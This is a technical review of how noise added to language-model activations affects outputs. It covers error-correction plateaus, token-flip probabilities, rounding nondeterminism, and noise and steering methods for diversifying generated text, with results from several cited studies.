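Attention can amplify noise. In the random-weight case that Haris and colleagues analyse, each token attends to a single other token, and noise can change which one, so that the output comes from a different token. Their theory leaves out residual connections and normalization. In tests on real models with 256-token inputs, they found that only 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence on the output, with the first and last the most influential. The same noise should therefore affect the output much more at some tokens than at others.

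Interactions between layers may also damp the noise. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. They studied the layers' own outputs, however, and a layer may respond differently to random noise added from outside.

### The argument for error correction

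Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory based on superposition predicted them. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "this text is in French", which the network represents as a direction in activation space. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also adds a small component along the directions of many inactive ones.

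Suppose a model has 20,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, and 100 features are active with a strength of 1. Two unrelated directions overlap by about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. The 100 overlaps with any one inactive feature have random signs, so they add up to about √100/64 = 0.16, and every inactive feature looks about 16% active. If the next layer used these readings unfiltered, it would compute with thousands of false signals and pass on a larger error to the layer after it. Hänni and colleagues argued in a 2024 theoretical paper that a network computing in superposition must suppress this interference. A simple threshold could do this by treating any reading below, say, 0.5 as zero.

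A network that suppresses interference between features would also suppress small random noise, because the noise looks like interference. For randomly oriented features, the interference on an inactive feature has a typical size of |h|/√d, which is the RMS of the activation. The noise adds a component of typical size s, so the relative amplitude is also the ratio of noise to interference. At a relative amplitude of 0.175, the noise is about a sixth as large as the interference, and it raises the total by only 1.5% because their squares add. Training probably arranges features so that they interfere less than random ones, which would make the noise more noticeable.

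In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, a reader offered a rival explanation that doesn't require superposition. The reader argued that any model that works well must be flat around normal inputs, meaning that small changes have little effect on its output. For example, the same exam question can follow different sets of worked examples, which make the activations slightly different each time. The right answer is the same, so a model that gets it right can't be very sensitive to these differences. Training doesn't require the same stability around activations that never occur.

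Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive but not what mechanism makes it so. The distance between late-layer activations, measured before the final softmax, showed the same plateaus, which suggests that they don't appear just because the softmax hides changes. I think the two accounts are compatible, since a threshold is one way for training to produce the stability that correct answers require.

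If plateaus come from suppressing small false signals, as in the error-correction theory, then an artificial activation assembled from genuine features should have one too. Giglemiani and colleagues built such activations using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to break activations down into features. They found weaker plateaus around these than around real activations, even after matching how common the features were and how similar their directions were. This is evidence against the theory but doesn't refute it, because SAE features are imperfect guesses at the model's own. The result fits better with the idea that the model's response is flat around familiar inputs.

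### Which directions get through

The theory also predicts that perturbations along a feature should have more effect than perturbations spread over many features. Heimersheim and Mendel first tested this by pushing activations towards those of other texts, and the output changed after a smaller push than with random directions. They later noted that they were less confident in this result, because better random baselines might explain much of the difference. Directions drawn without regard to the covariance of real activations, as in ordinary Gaussian noise, had much less effect than either.

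A more careful test came two years later. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed an early layer of Gemma-2-9B along pairs of directions and mixtures of the two. For each mixture they found the smallest perturbation that pushed the response at the second-to-last layer past a fixed threshold. They then fitted the curve

x^p + y^p = 1

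where x and y are the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions, each measured in units of what that direction needs on its own. If p = 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, and a mixture works as well as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger.

| Type of direction | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts (such as "He ran home" and "She ran home") | 2.42 |
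| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimized to have a large downstream effect | 2.21 |
| Difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The first three types are candidates for the model's real features, and the last three are controls. One control, the difference between randomly paired texts, has the statistics of real activations but no shared concept, so it addresses much of the earlier concern about baselines. The result for matched prompts held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

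The exponent matters because the theory can't work with p = 2. The response would then depend on a single d-by-d matrix, which has at most d independent directions of sensitivity, so it couldn't single out 20,000 features in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

However, the measured effect is small. An even mixture of n equally sensitive, perpendicular directions has to be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a perturbation along one of them to have the same impact. At p = 2.42, this factor is 1.06 for two directions, and would be about 2 for 4,096 if the same rule held. The true exponent may be higher, because imperfect guesses at the features pull the estimate towards 2. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which dropped to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions were somewhat misaligned. They also say that the plateaus could reflect general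 learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region where normal ones lie.

According to all these accounts, models best tolerate perturbations that spread over every direction, as Gaussian noise does. This is good for reliability but bad for exploration, since a push of the same size along a meaningful direction would usually have a larger effect. But at some angles, random directions may have had as much effect as the feature directions on up to 37% of prompts.

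Direct evidence on larger models is limited. The plateau measurements only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. Fornasiere and colleagues tested models with up to 36 billion, but their results show tolerance in the final answer, not flatness inside the network.

### When a small change flips a word

A plateau is only approximately flat. Suppose two words have probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, and noise swaps their probabilities. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after is 0.0002, which is far too small to see on a plot of a plateau. But a model that always picks the most likely word now picks a different one.

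To estimate how often this happens, let m be the logit of the top word minus the logit of the runner-up. This margin depends on the activation h. For a small change e, the first-order approximation is

m(h + e) ≈ m(h) + g · e

where g is the gradient of the margin, a vector that gives the change in m per unit change in each entry of h. If the entries of e are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s, then g · e is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and standard deviation s|g|. The runner-up overtakes the top word when m + g · e is below zero, so

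P(flip) ≈ Φ(−m / (s|g|))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. The next table uses s|g| = 0.2, which means that the noise typically moves the margin by 0.2.

| Margin m | Split between the two words | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52–48 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 55–45 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 62–38 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 73–27 | 1 in 3.5 million |

In the last row, a sampler choosing between these two words at temperature 1 would pick the runner-up 27% of the time, while noise of this size would practically never promote it. In the earlier example, "river" led "thief" by a margin of 2, so s|g| would have to be 2, ten times larger, for "thief" to overtake it even 16% of the time. Small noise does flip near-ties, but ordinary sampling already picks either word with nearly equal probability in those cases. Small activation noise can therefore make a deterministic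 model's output vary, but flipping near-ties adds little variety to a model that already samples at temperature 1.

The more close calls an answer contains, the more likely noise is to flip at least one word. If ten words each have a margion of 0.2, and so a 16% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%, when the noise is independent at each word. If one noise draw is used for the whole answer, the outcomes are not independent. The chance would stay at 16% if the gradients all pointed the same way, and in practice it is probably between 16% and 82%.

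In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) recorded the margin at 32,640 positions in Wikipedia text for Qwen2.5-0.5B. It was below 0.05 at 4.3% of positions, below 0.25 at 17%, and at least 1 at 48%. With these margins and s|g| = 0.2 everywhere, the formula predicts a flip at about 5.7% of positions, or one word in 18. At that rate, almost every 100-word answer would contain at least one flip. These margins come from a very small model run on text it did not generate, and a larger model continuing its own text would have fewer small margins.

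When the noise is small, only margins near zero matter, and the formula simplifies to

flip rate ≈ 0.4 · f · s|g|

where f is the fraction of positions per unit of margin near zero, about 0.86 here. Halving the noise halves the number of flips. No amplitude is completely safe, and a long enough answer will eventually contain a tie close enough for any amount of noise to decide.

### Where the linear approximation fails

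The formula assumes that g stays constant as the noise moves the activation. That is reasonable well inside a plateau but wrong near its edge, where the response can jump. A gradient measured at the centre would then badly underestimate the chance of a flip.

Curvature can matter even without a jump. The next term in the expansion shifts the average margin by

½ · s² · (the sum of the curvatures along all d directions)

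If s = 0.175 and the margin curves downward by only 0.005 along each of 4,096 directions, the average shift is −0.31, which is enough to reverse a margin of 0.2. The formula has no term for this shift because it assumes the noise is as likely to help the top word as to hurt it.

The derivation also considers only one alternative to the top word, but when several words have scores close to the top word's, any of them can overtake it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which holds for changes of any size. The top word loses its place if any other word's score gains on it by more than the original gap between the two. Within the linear approximation, adding up each alternative's chance of overtaking the top word gives an upper limit on the chance that the top word changes.

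Noise usually enters at many layers and tokens, each with its own gradient. If the draws are independent, s|g| becomes s · √(|g₁|² + |g₂|² + …). If every location shares one draw, it becomes s · |g₁ + g₂ + …|, which can be much larger or smaller than with independent draws. An experimenter can avoid computing these gradients by running the same text under many noise draws and measuring the standard deviation of the margin.

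### A natural experiment with rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding constantly adds tiny perturbations to a language model's calculations. The rounding depends on the number format and on how many prompts the computer processes at once. As a result, even a model that always picks the most likely word often gives different answers to the same prompt.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared runs on single prompts with runs in batches of 32. In one test, the top word changed at 62 of the 32,640 positions, all with a margin below 0.05. In another, they switched from the FP16 format to BF16, which makes the rounding errors eight times larger, and the number of flips rose about sevenfold, from 45 to 320. Given the measured size of the errors and the distribution of margins, the flip formula predicts roughly 120 and 860 flips. The predicted increase is also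 about sevenfold, but both predictions are more than twice the observed counts. Rounding errors aren't Gaussian (about half were exactly zero), which probably accounts for part of the gap.

Du and colleagues show that whether the answers diverge depends more on the margin than on the size of the disturbance inside the model. They gave 100 maths problems to TinyLlama-1.1B in both formats, and 59 of the answers differed. At the points they compared, the difference in the last layer's activations was about the same whether or not the answers diverged (1.02 and 1.14). The average margin was 0.04 where they diverged and 5.7 where they didn't.

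Rounding is an imperfect substitute for activation noise. Du and colleagues estimate that almost all of the error in TinyLlama's logits arises in the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix, after the last layer that could have shrunk it. These experiments therefore support the account of flips but don't measure how much the layers reduce noise.

### After the first flip

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how the computation changes before and after a flip in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, again using rounding errors. They compared the keys and values that the model caches for each token with those from a reference run. The difference stayed small and showed no upward drift until the first flip, then jumped at the first differing word to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level. The two runs therefore stay close until a near-tie separates them, rather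 than drifting apart as errors accumulate from token to token.

Flips occurred at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. At a rate of 0.5% per token, 39% of 100-token answers and 99% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one flip, which is why long reasoning is so sensitive to small perturbations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more than 90% of a reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a much more precise format. Higher precision also tended to delay the first difference.

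In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the new word was always among the top three candidates. Such a flip may change only the phrasing. In Du and colleagues' test, 41% of TinyLlama's answers were identical in both formats, but 58% reached the same final number. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text only 26% of the time, but its programs gave the same outcome on 98% of problems.

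Flipped tokens sometimes change the final answer. On maths problems, 19 of 100 answers from Qwen2.5-3B were right in one number format and wrong in the other. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the average score differed by just one point. Digits were eight times more common among the flipped tokens than among all tokens, and a changed digit can alter everything that follows.

A model can also recover from a perturbation while generating text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a steering vector pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the model sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question with the steering still on. Smaller models rarely did this. The result suggests that a large model may be able to correct some errors that persist through its layers, though nobody has shown the same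 recovery under random noise.

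## Using random noise to vary generated text

Random noise can replace temperature or be used with it. If the model always picks its most likely word, the noise is the only source of differences between answers, but if the model samples, the noise changes the probabilities it samples from. Most experiments add noise to a model that already samples at temperature 1. This is a demanding test, because sampling already varies the choice between words with nearly equal probabilities, so noise that only changes those choices adds little.

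### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU measures how much a batch of outputs repeats the same wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score across the batch, with each output scored against all the others as references. Researchers often report 1 − self-BLEU, so a higher number means more variety. Two stories with the same plot can get a high score on this measure if they use different words.

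The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many distinct texts a batch contains. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of the n texts, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarities usually come from a separate model that turns each text into a vector representing its meaning. If λ(1), …, λ(n) are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

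Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ(i) · ln λ(i))

This measure estimates how many distinct stories a batch contains. Fifty copies of one story score 1, fifty unrelated stories score 50, and a batch with ten copies each of five unrelated stories scores 5. Two stories with a similarity of 0.6 count as about 1.65 stories. The measure captures differences in ideas better than self-BLEU does, but the vectors used to compare stories also reflect style and mistakes, so a batch can score well because its stories contain different mistakes.

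For tasks with right answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 16 attempts include a right answer 81% of the time. Averaged over many questions, pass@k can rise even when the accuracy of single attempts (pass@1) stays the same. Suppose a model always gets one question right and always gets another wrong. Its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. If noise changes the two probabilities to 90% and 10%, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@16 is 91%. Pass@k rises when noise gives the model some chance on questions it would otherwise almost always get wrong, so it isn't a direct measure of variety.

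Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize a right answer, for example by running a program against tests. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the number of attempts grows, the chance of at least one right answer approaches 100% whenever p is above zero, but a majority vote settles on the right answer only if it is the most common one. Extra variety can therefore make a vote less accurate. In the paper's experiments on maths problems, varied prompts gave no consistent gain under voting.

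### Noise without sampling

*Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling* gets all its randomness from noise. It criticizes ordinary sampling for making the random choice after the model has finished computing, and then requiring the model to continue from that choice.

The project demonstrates its method on a half-finished rap battle between William Rowe Hamilton and Lord Kelvin, where the most likely next word is "energy". With rotations of up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees), far above the recommended maximum of 0.1, the top word changed but generally stayed reasonable. The plateaus in GPT-2 small also ended at 40 degrees. Noise in the middle layers caused the largest jumps in the output. These are the developer's own observations, without diversity scores, an accuracy benchmark or a comparison with temperature. They show that the method can produce readable text, but not that it works better than sampling.

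Latent reasoning models do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, so temperature has nothing to act on and noise is needed to vary the reasoning. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) adds Gumbel noise as such a model builds these vectors. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the model scored 26.7% without noise. With noise, single attempts did clearly worse, but 64 attempts included a right answer for 46.7% or 50.0% of the problems, depending on the amount of noise. This compares one attempt with 64, although without noise all 64 would have been identical. The amount of noise is hard to set because, according to *GTS* (2026), weak noise produces too little exploration in these models and strong noise scatters the reasoning.

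### Arabic stories for reading tests

Khalid and colleagues made the fullest comparison of injection sites. Their application was reading tests for young children, which need many short stories that differ in plot but are equally easy to read. Five models with up to 9 billion parameters each wrote 50 stories under seven conditions. One was ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0. Two used temperature 1.8, choosing either from the 40 most likely words (top-k) or from the smallest set of words that holds 90% of the probability (top-p). The other four added noise scaled to each model, apparently on top of ordinary sampling.

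This table gives the percentage of stories that became repetitive or incoherent. AENI is the version of attention noise that depends on how concentrated the model's attention is.

| Condition | ALLaM 7B | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | Jais 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.8, top-k | 0% | 84% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Temperature 1.8, top-p | 4% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
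| Embedding noise | 22% | 0% | 22% | 2% | 100% |
| Attention noise | 28% | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| AENI | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1.8, most of AceGPT's stories and at least half of Phi-4-mini's collapsed, but collapse was rare in the other three models. Residual noise, which is added to the full block output, never caused collapse. The next table compares each model at temperature 1.0 with the same model under residual noise. Quality is the average of four scores out of ten from an AI judge, GPT-5.3 Chat, which also estimated the school grade each story would suit.

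| Model | Vendi score | 1 − self-BLEU | Quality | Typical grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 7.23 → 7.30 | 3 → 3 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.78 → 5.11 | 4 → 4 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 7.97 → 8.33 | 3 → 3 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 0.76 → 0.93 | 8.08 → 6.97 | 2 → 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 4.64 → 3.67 | 4 → 5 |

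Diversity rose in all five models, but the gains for Fanar and AceGPT are small enough that they could be due to chance. Each diversity (Vendi) score comes from one batch of 50 stories, and the paper's significance tests cover quality and rule-breaking but not diversity. Quality fell in three models, but only the drop for Jais was statistically significant. Only ALLaM clearly improved, with noticeably more diversity and no loss of quality.

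The stories also had to follow rules, such as using the present tense and including both a boy and a girl. Even without noise, the average story broke about three of the seven rules checked. The largest increase from residual noise was 0.78 violations per story, in Phi-4-mini.

AENI was almost as safe as residual noise but did less for diversity. ALLaM's Vendi score barely rose (7.14 to 7.19), and Fanar's fell to 8.10 while its quality dropped to 6.39. The paper's claim that both methods consistently improve diversity is therefore too strong. Plain attention noise gave ALLaM a Vendi score of 9.51, but its quality was only 2.55, so much of the measured diversity probably came from damaged text.

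High temperature also made some stories harder to read. The typical reading grade rose from 3 to 5 or 6 for both ALLaM and Fanar, and quality fell to about 5 for ALLaM and 4 for Fanar. Khalid and colleagues argue that a flatter distribution leads a model to choose rarer, more adult words, whereas noise can change the plot without making the language harder. On a standard readability formula, where lower scores mean harder text, Fanar's score fell from 79 to 53, which is consistent with the judge's grades. But ALLaM's top-p stories scored 77, slightly easier than the originals at 70.

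Jais is a counterexample to the case against raising the temperature. With top-k sampling at a temperature of 1.8, its Vendi score rose from 4.71 to 6.37, its quality score was 8.18, and its stories stayed at grade 2. This increase in diversity was 70% of the gain from residual noise, with none of the loss in quality.

The study tests only one noise level and has no results for temperatures between 1.0 and 1.8, the range that anyone tuning the temperature would try first. An AI judge scored the quality, the reading level and four of the seven rules, and was also told to flag collapsed stories. It saw the stories in shuffled batches of ten, which should reduce bias between conditions, but no Arabic teacher checked its scores. The results show that residual noise is safer than temperature 1.8 for most of these models, but not that it beats a well-chosen temperature.

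### Random vectors after a maths problem

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) compares noise with a range of temperatures. Its method appends random vectors to the prompt instead of adding noise to existing activations. Each vector's entries are drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the numbers in the model's embedding table. The method usually places 20 vectors right after the question and draws a new set for every attempt. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the question's own activations don't change and the noise reaches the answer only through attention.

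The share of an attention head's weight that goes to the random vectors is

w = L / (L + n · e^g)

Here L is the number of random vectors, n is the number of real tokens, and g measures how much more strongly the head attends to a real token than to a random one. If g = 0 and the prompt has 100 tokens, 20 random vectors get 17% of the attention at first and 3% after another 500 tokens. In the experiments, g also tended to grow, which makes the random vectors' influence fade faster. The method therefore mostly affects the beginning of an answer.

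Random vectors affect the first word differently from temperature. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, they moved 22% of the first word's probability to words outside the original top ten, compared with 5% for temperature 2 and 29% for temperature 3. They also changed the ranking of the words, which temperature can't do. Accuracy was 73.3% with the random vectors, 73.9% without noise and 20.8% at temperature 2. This accuracy comparison favours the random vectors, because they mainly affected the start of the answer, while the high temperature applied to all of it.

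The comparison of pass@16 is fairer. It uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialized in maths.

| Setting | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 91.8% | 20.0% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 91.6% | 23.3% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 90.4% | 23.3% |
| Temperature 1.8 | 82.4% | 6.7% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 68.4% | 6.7% |
| Falling steadily from 2.0 to 1.0 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Random vectors at temperature 1.0 | 92.8% | 36.7% |

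Temperature 1.8, the setting in the story study, is past the point where this model breaks down. On MATH-500, the random vectors beat the best temperature by one percentage point, or five problems out of 500. On AIME24, they solved 11 of the 30 problems, compared with seven at the best temperature. They solved every problem that was solved at temperature 1.0, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would go the same way about one time in 16, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

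Much of the gain on AIME24 also didn't depend on varying the noise between attempts. Using the same set of random vectors for all 16 attempts raised the score to 30.0%, which accounts for three of the five extra problems solved. The injection seems to help partly by making the model less certain about its opening words, regardless of which vectors are used.

If the opening is what matters, changing only the first token of the reasoning is a simpler way to vary it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) does this by choosing among eight candidate tokens. This gave a higher pass@k than temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6, especially with 8 to 32 attempts, and largely preserved pass@1. Comparing this method with the random vectors would show whether the vectors do more than change how an answer begins.

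A larger experiment found a much bigger effect. The researchers took 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four tries and gave it eight more attempts at each. It solved 23.8% of them at least once with ordinary sampling and 49.7% with random vectors. The accuracy of single attempts also rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, so the vectors did more than make the attempts more varied. However, the researchers chose these problems because ordinary sampling had mostly failed on them, which favours any method that fails on different problems. On five maths tests, the model averaged 43.8% after fine-tuning on the correct solutions from random vectors and 42.1% after fine-tuning on those from ordinary sampling.

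The vectors can also lower accuracy. Putting them after the question cut the 7-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 84% to 54% when the prompt was plain text without a chat format. The largest improvement was for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model with a chat format it wasn't trained on. Random vectors in front of the prompt raised its MATH-500 score from 34.4% to 61.6%, but the same model scored 61.4% with plain text and no noise.

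Scaling the vectors by anything from a quarter to four times kept accuracy within about one point, perhaps because normalization removes most differences in length before the attention step. The number of vectors mattered more, and with 128 of them accuracy was lower than without noise.

The evidence that noise beats a tuned temperature is therefore limited to hard problems that have checkable answers and that the model attempts many times. Nobody has compared the two methods on stories, and on MATH-500 the difference is too small to matter.

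### One noise draw per answer

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, add noise to the output of each normalization layer:

y = norm(x) + z, with z drawn from N(μ, σ²)

Population Bayesian Transformers, as the method is called, draws the noise z once for each layer at the start of an answer and reuses it at every token. As with the shared draws in uncertainty estimation, each answer then comes from a slightly different model. The method is motivated by Bayesian statistics but is not claimed to compute a true probability distribution over models. The noise is added to the rescaled copy of the residual stream that each block reads, so it reaches the stream itself only through the block's output.

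With σ = 0.02, Qwen3-1.7B solved 46.4% of the MATH-500 problems when the noise was held fixed and 40.2% when it changed at every token. This supports the argument from reinforcement learning that a perturbation should last for a whole attempt. It fits poorly with the expectation that fresh noise does less damage because it averages out. The test didn't include a run without noise, so it doesn't show how much the held noise lowered accuracy.

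The researchers also tested three models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Pass@1 was about the same with and without noise, but the models with noise scored higher as the number of attempts rose to 16. The paper shows this only as a chart. Most of these questions have ten options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer about 81% of the time. Noise could raise the score just by making a model guess on questions it would otherwise get wrong every time. Competition maths is a better test because guesses are much less likely to be right.

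On 100 open-ended questions, the noisy models' answers were further apart in meaning, though this result is again shown only in a chart. When asked for a short, hard question to humanity, Qwen3-8B wrote "Does this question have an answer?" at temperature 1 and "What is the nature of reality?" with noise. The researchers didn't try a range of temperatures or noise levels, so we can't tell whether a better temperature would have done as well.

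The method may be more useful for producing practice attempts in reinforcement learning. Four models were trained on 400 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. Using noisy copies of the models to generate these attempts raised their average test scores by 1.2 to 4.2 points.

### Random words in the prompt

Putting a random word in front of the request is a much easier way to add noise, and it works with models whose activations only their developers can access. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, gave four models 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and repeated each one 100 times at temperature 0.9. For a typical request, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave 18 different names among its 1,000 answers. With a random word in front of the request, it gave 35.

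But most of the new names were rare. The entropy of the list rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, from 16 different names to 18. Adding up to ten random words didn't help more than adding one. The paper also reports that meaningless strings work, but its scores for them are identical to those for random words, which looks like a copying error.

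Random text helps less on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. It solved 82.1% of them with the ordinary prompt, 81.6% with lines of nonsense verse added, and 89.9% with varied advice on how to approach the problem. When they varied the relevance of the added text, ideas about the problem helped most, while baking tips and repeating the question didn't help. Relevant text also helped on another programming test, where varied instructions beat the best temperature tested between 0 and 1.4 by 2.6%.

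Zhang and colleagues tested having the model write a random string and then use it as a seed for the answer. They calculated that about 0.3% of the variety in the strings carried over to the answers. When the model instead planned a set of different outlines and wrote one answer from each, the figure was 55%. On a benchmark that counts how many of 20 answers are really different, Qwen3-4B scored 11 with plain sampling, 6 with random strings and 14 with outlines.

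These results don't carry over directly to activation noise. A model can learn to ignore irrelevant text because such text occurs in its training data, but its training probably never included random vectors or noise in its layers. The results still set a higher standard for comparison. Neither the story study nor the maths study used varied outlines or advice as a baseline. For stories, asking for 50 different plots first might well work better than noise.

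Ordinary sampling can also produce more variety without changing any probabilities. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) does this with arithmetic sampling. Each possible answer is represented as a slice of a circle, sized by its probability. Independent attempts pick random points, which can land in the same slice. Arithmetic sampling spaces the points evenly, so three attempts are always a third of a turn apart. On questions with several good answers, this covered 2 to 4 percentage points more of the answers people give. Arranging the vocabulary so that similar words sit next to each other added up to another 0.33 points. The gain is small, but each attempt has exactly the same quality as before, and the method needs almost no extra computation.

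### Ideas or wording

Raising the temperature mostly changes the wording. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model reduce each output to a short outline and scored how much the outlines differed. For Qwen3-4B on everyday open-ended questions, the score was 0.13 at both the default temperature and 1.5, but rose to 0.24 when the model planned different outlines first. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a high temperature reduced the overlap in wording without a comparable increase in structural variety.

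In the story study, the wording scores of three models barely changed under residual noise, while their Vendi scores rose. This suggests that the content changed, but the rise was small for two of the models, and Phi-4-mini's came with a large drop in quality. In ALLaM and Jais, both wording and content became more varied. Nobody counted plots, settings or characters, so the claim that noise produced new stories rests on the Vendi score, which is calculated from text vectors.

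The maths study has better evidence. The researchers generated 300 solutions to each of 64 problems with and without random vectors, and grouped them by meaning. With the vectors, the groups were 5.4 times as far apart, but solutions within a group were no more spread out. This pattern would be expected from new approaches, since rewording alone would also spread out the solutions within each group. Different approaches don't always produce a wider range of answers, though. On one AIME problem, 16 attempts produced 10 different final answers without the vectors and 11 with them. The correct answer appeared only once, in an attempt with the vectors.

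A more direct test of whether a noise draw selects an idea would be to generate several answers from each draw. If it does, answers that share a draw should share a plot or a method even when temperature sampling changes their wording. Zhang and colleagues generated several answers from each of a set of outlines, and found that answers from different outlines differed more than answers from the same one.

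## Choosing perturbations deliberately and training models with noise

Random noise changes a model's behaviour inefficiently, because very little of it lies along any direction that affects the output, and later layers tend to shrink its effect. To get more change from a perturbation of the same size, an experimenter can calculate a direction that the model responds to, or train the model until its answers depend on the noise. Noise may also help during reinforcement learning, even if it only occasionally produces a good answer, because training makes such answers more common.

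### A direction that makes an agent less certain

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, looked for a direction that makes a model less sure of what to do. They tested the open model Mixtral-8x7B on a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons and gets a random number of points each time. The model wrote a short thought before each choice. The points had a standard deviation of 10, so it takes hundreds of presses to tell an average of 99 from an average of 101. But the model usually settled on one button after a few rounds, often the one with the lower average.

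Raising the temperature hardly changed this. The model kept favouring one button until the temperature was so high that it could no longer write a valid choice.

Entropic activation steering (EAST) starts from a log of games. For each round t of each game k, the researchers record the activation h(k,t) at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer. They then have the model complete the same prompt 25 times and calculate the entropy q(k,t) of its choices. The entropy is 0 if it always presses the same button and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it presses each half the time. The steering vector is

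u = (1/Z) · Σ q(k,t) · (h(k,t) − h̄(k))

where h̄(k) is the average activation in game k and Z is the sum of all the entropies. During a new game, they add βu to the activation of each newly generated token, usually with β = 2 at layer 16.

Subtracting each game's average was essential in their early experiments. It also makes u proportional to the covariance between entropy and activation within a game. For example, if a game has three rounds with entropies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the formula gives a third of the difference between the first activation and the last.

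With this vector added, Mixtral's choices became much more varied and it committed to a button later. Typical words in its thoughts included "superior" and "reinforces" without steering, and "variance" and "uncertainty" with it. Adding a vector made by shuffling the entries of u, which has the same length and distribution of values but a different direction, left the entropy of the choices unchanged. A vector calculated from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

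The comparison with the shuffled vector is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Entropy falls quickly as a game goes on, so u may partly represent how early it is in the game. The main experiments also measure how varied the agent's choices are, not how many points it earns, so they don't show that it explores well.

EAST uses the same vector in every run, so the variety comes from ordinary sampling by a model that the vector has made less certain.

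### Pushing parallel answers apart

Another approach is to generate several answers at once and give each a different push. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, do this at every token. Their method, STARS, collects the activations of N parallel answers at one layer as the columns of a matrix H, and looks for a matrix V of steering vectors that maximizes

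det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = αI

The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the steered activations. If two activations point the same way, the box is flat and the determinant is zero. The constraint makes the steering vectors perpendicular, each with length √α. The matrices that satisfy it form a (scaled) Stiefel manifold.

An exact search is too slow to run at every token, so STARS takes a single step:

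1. Pick N random directions that are perpendicular to all the current activations and to each other, and scale them to length √α.
2. Add a multiple of H to this starting matrix, using a formula for the step size that depends only on α and the singular values of H.
3. Adjust the result so that the vectors are again perpendicular and of length √α.

Zhu and colleagues report that this comes within about 2% of the full search's result in about 3% of the time.

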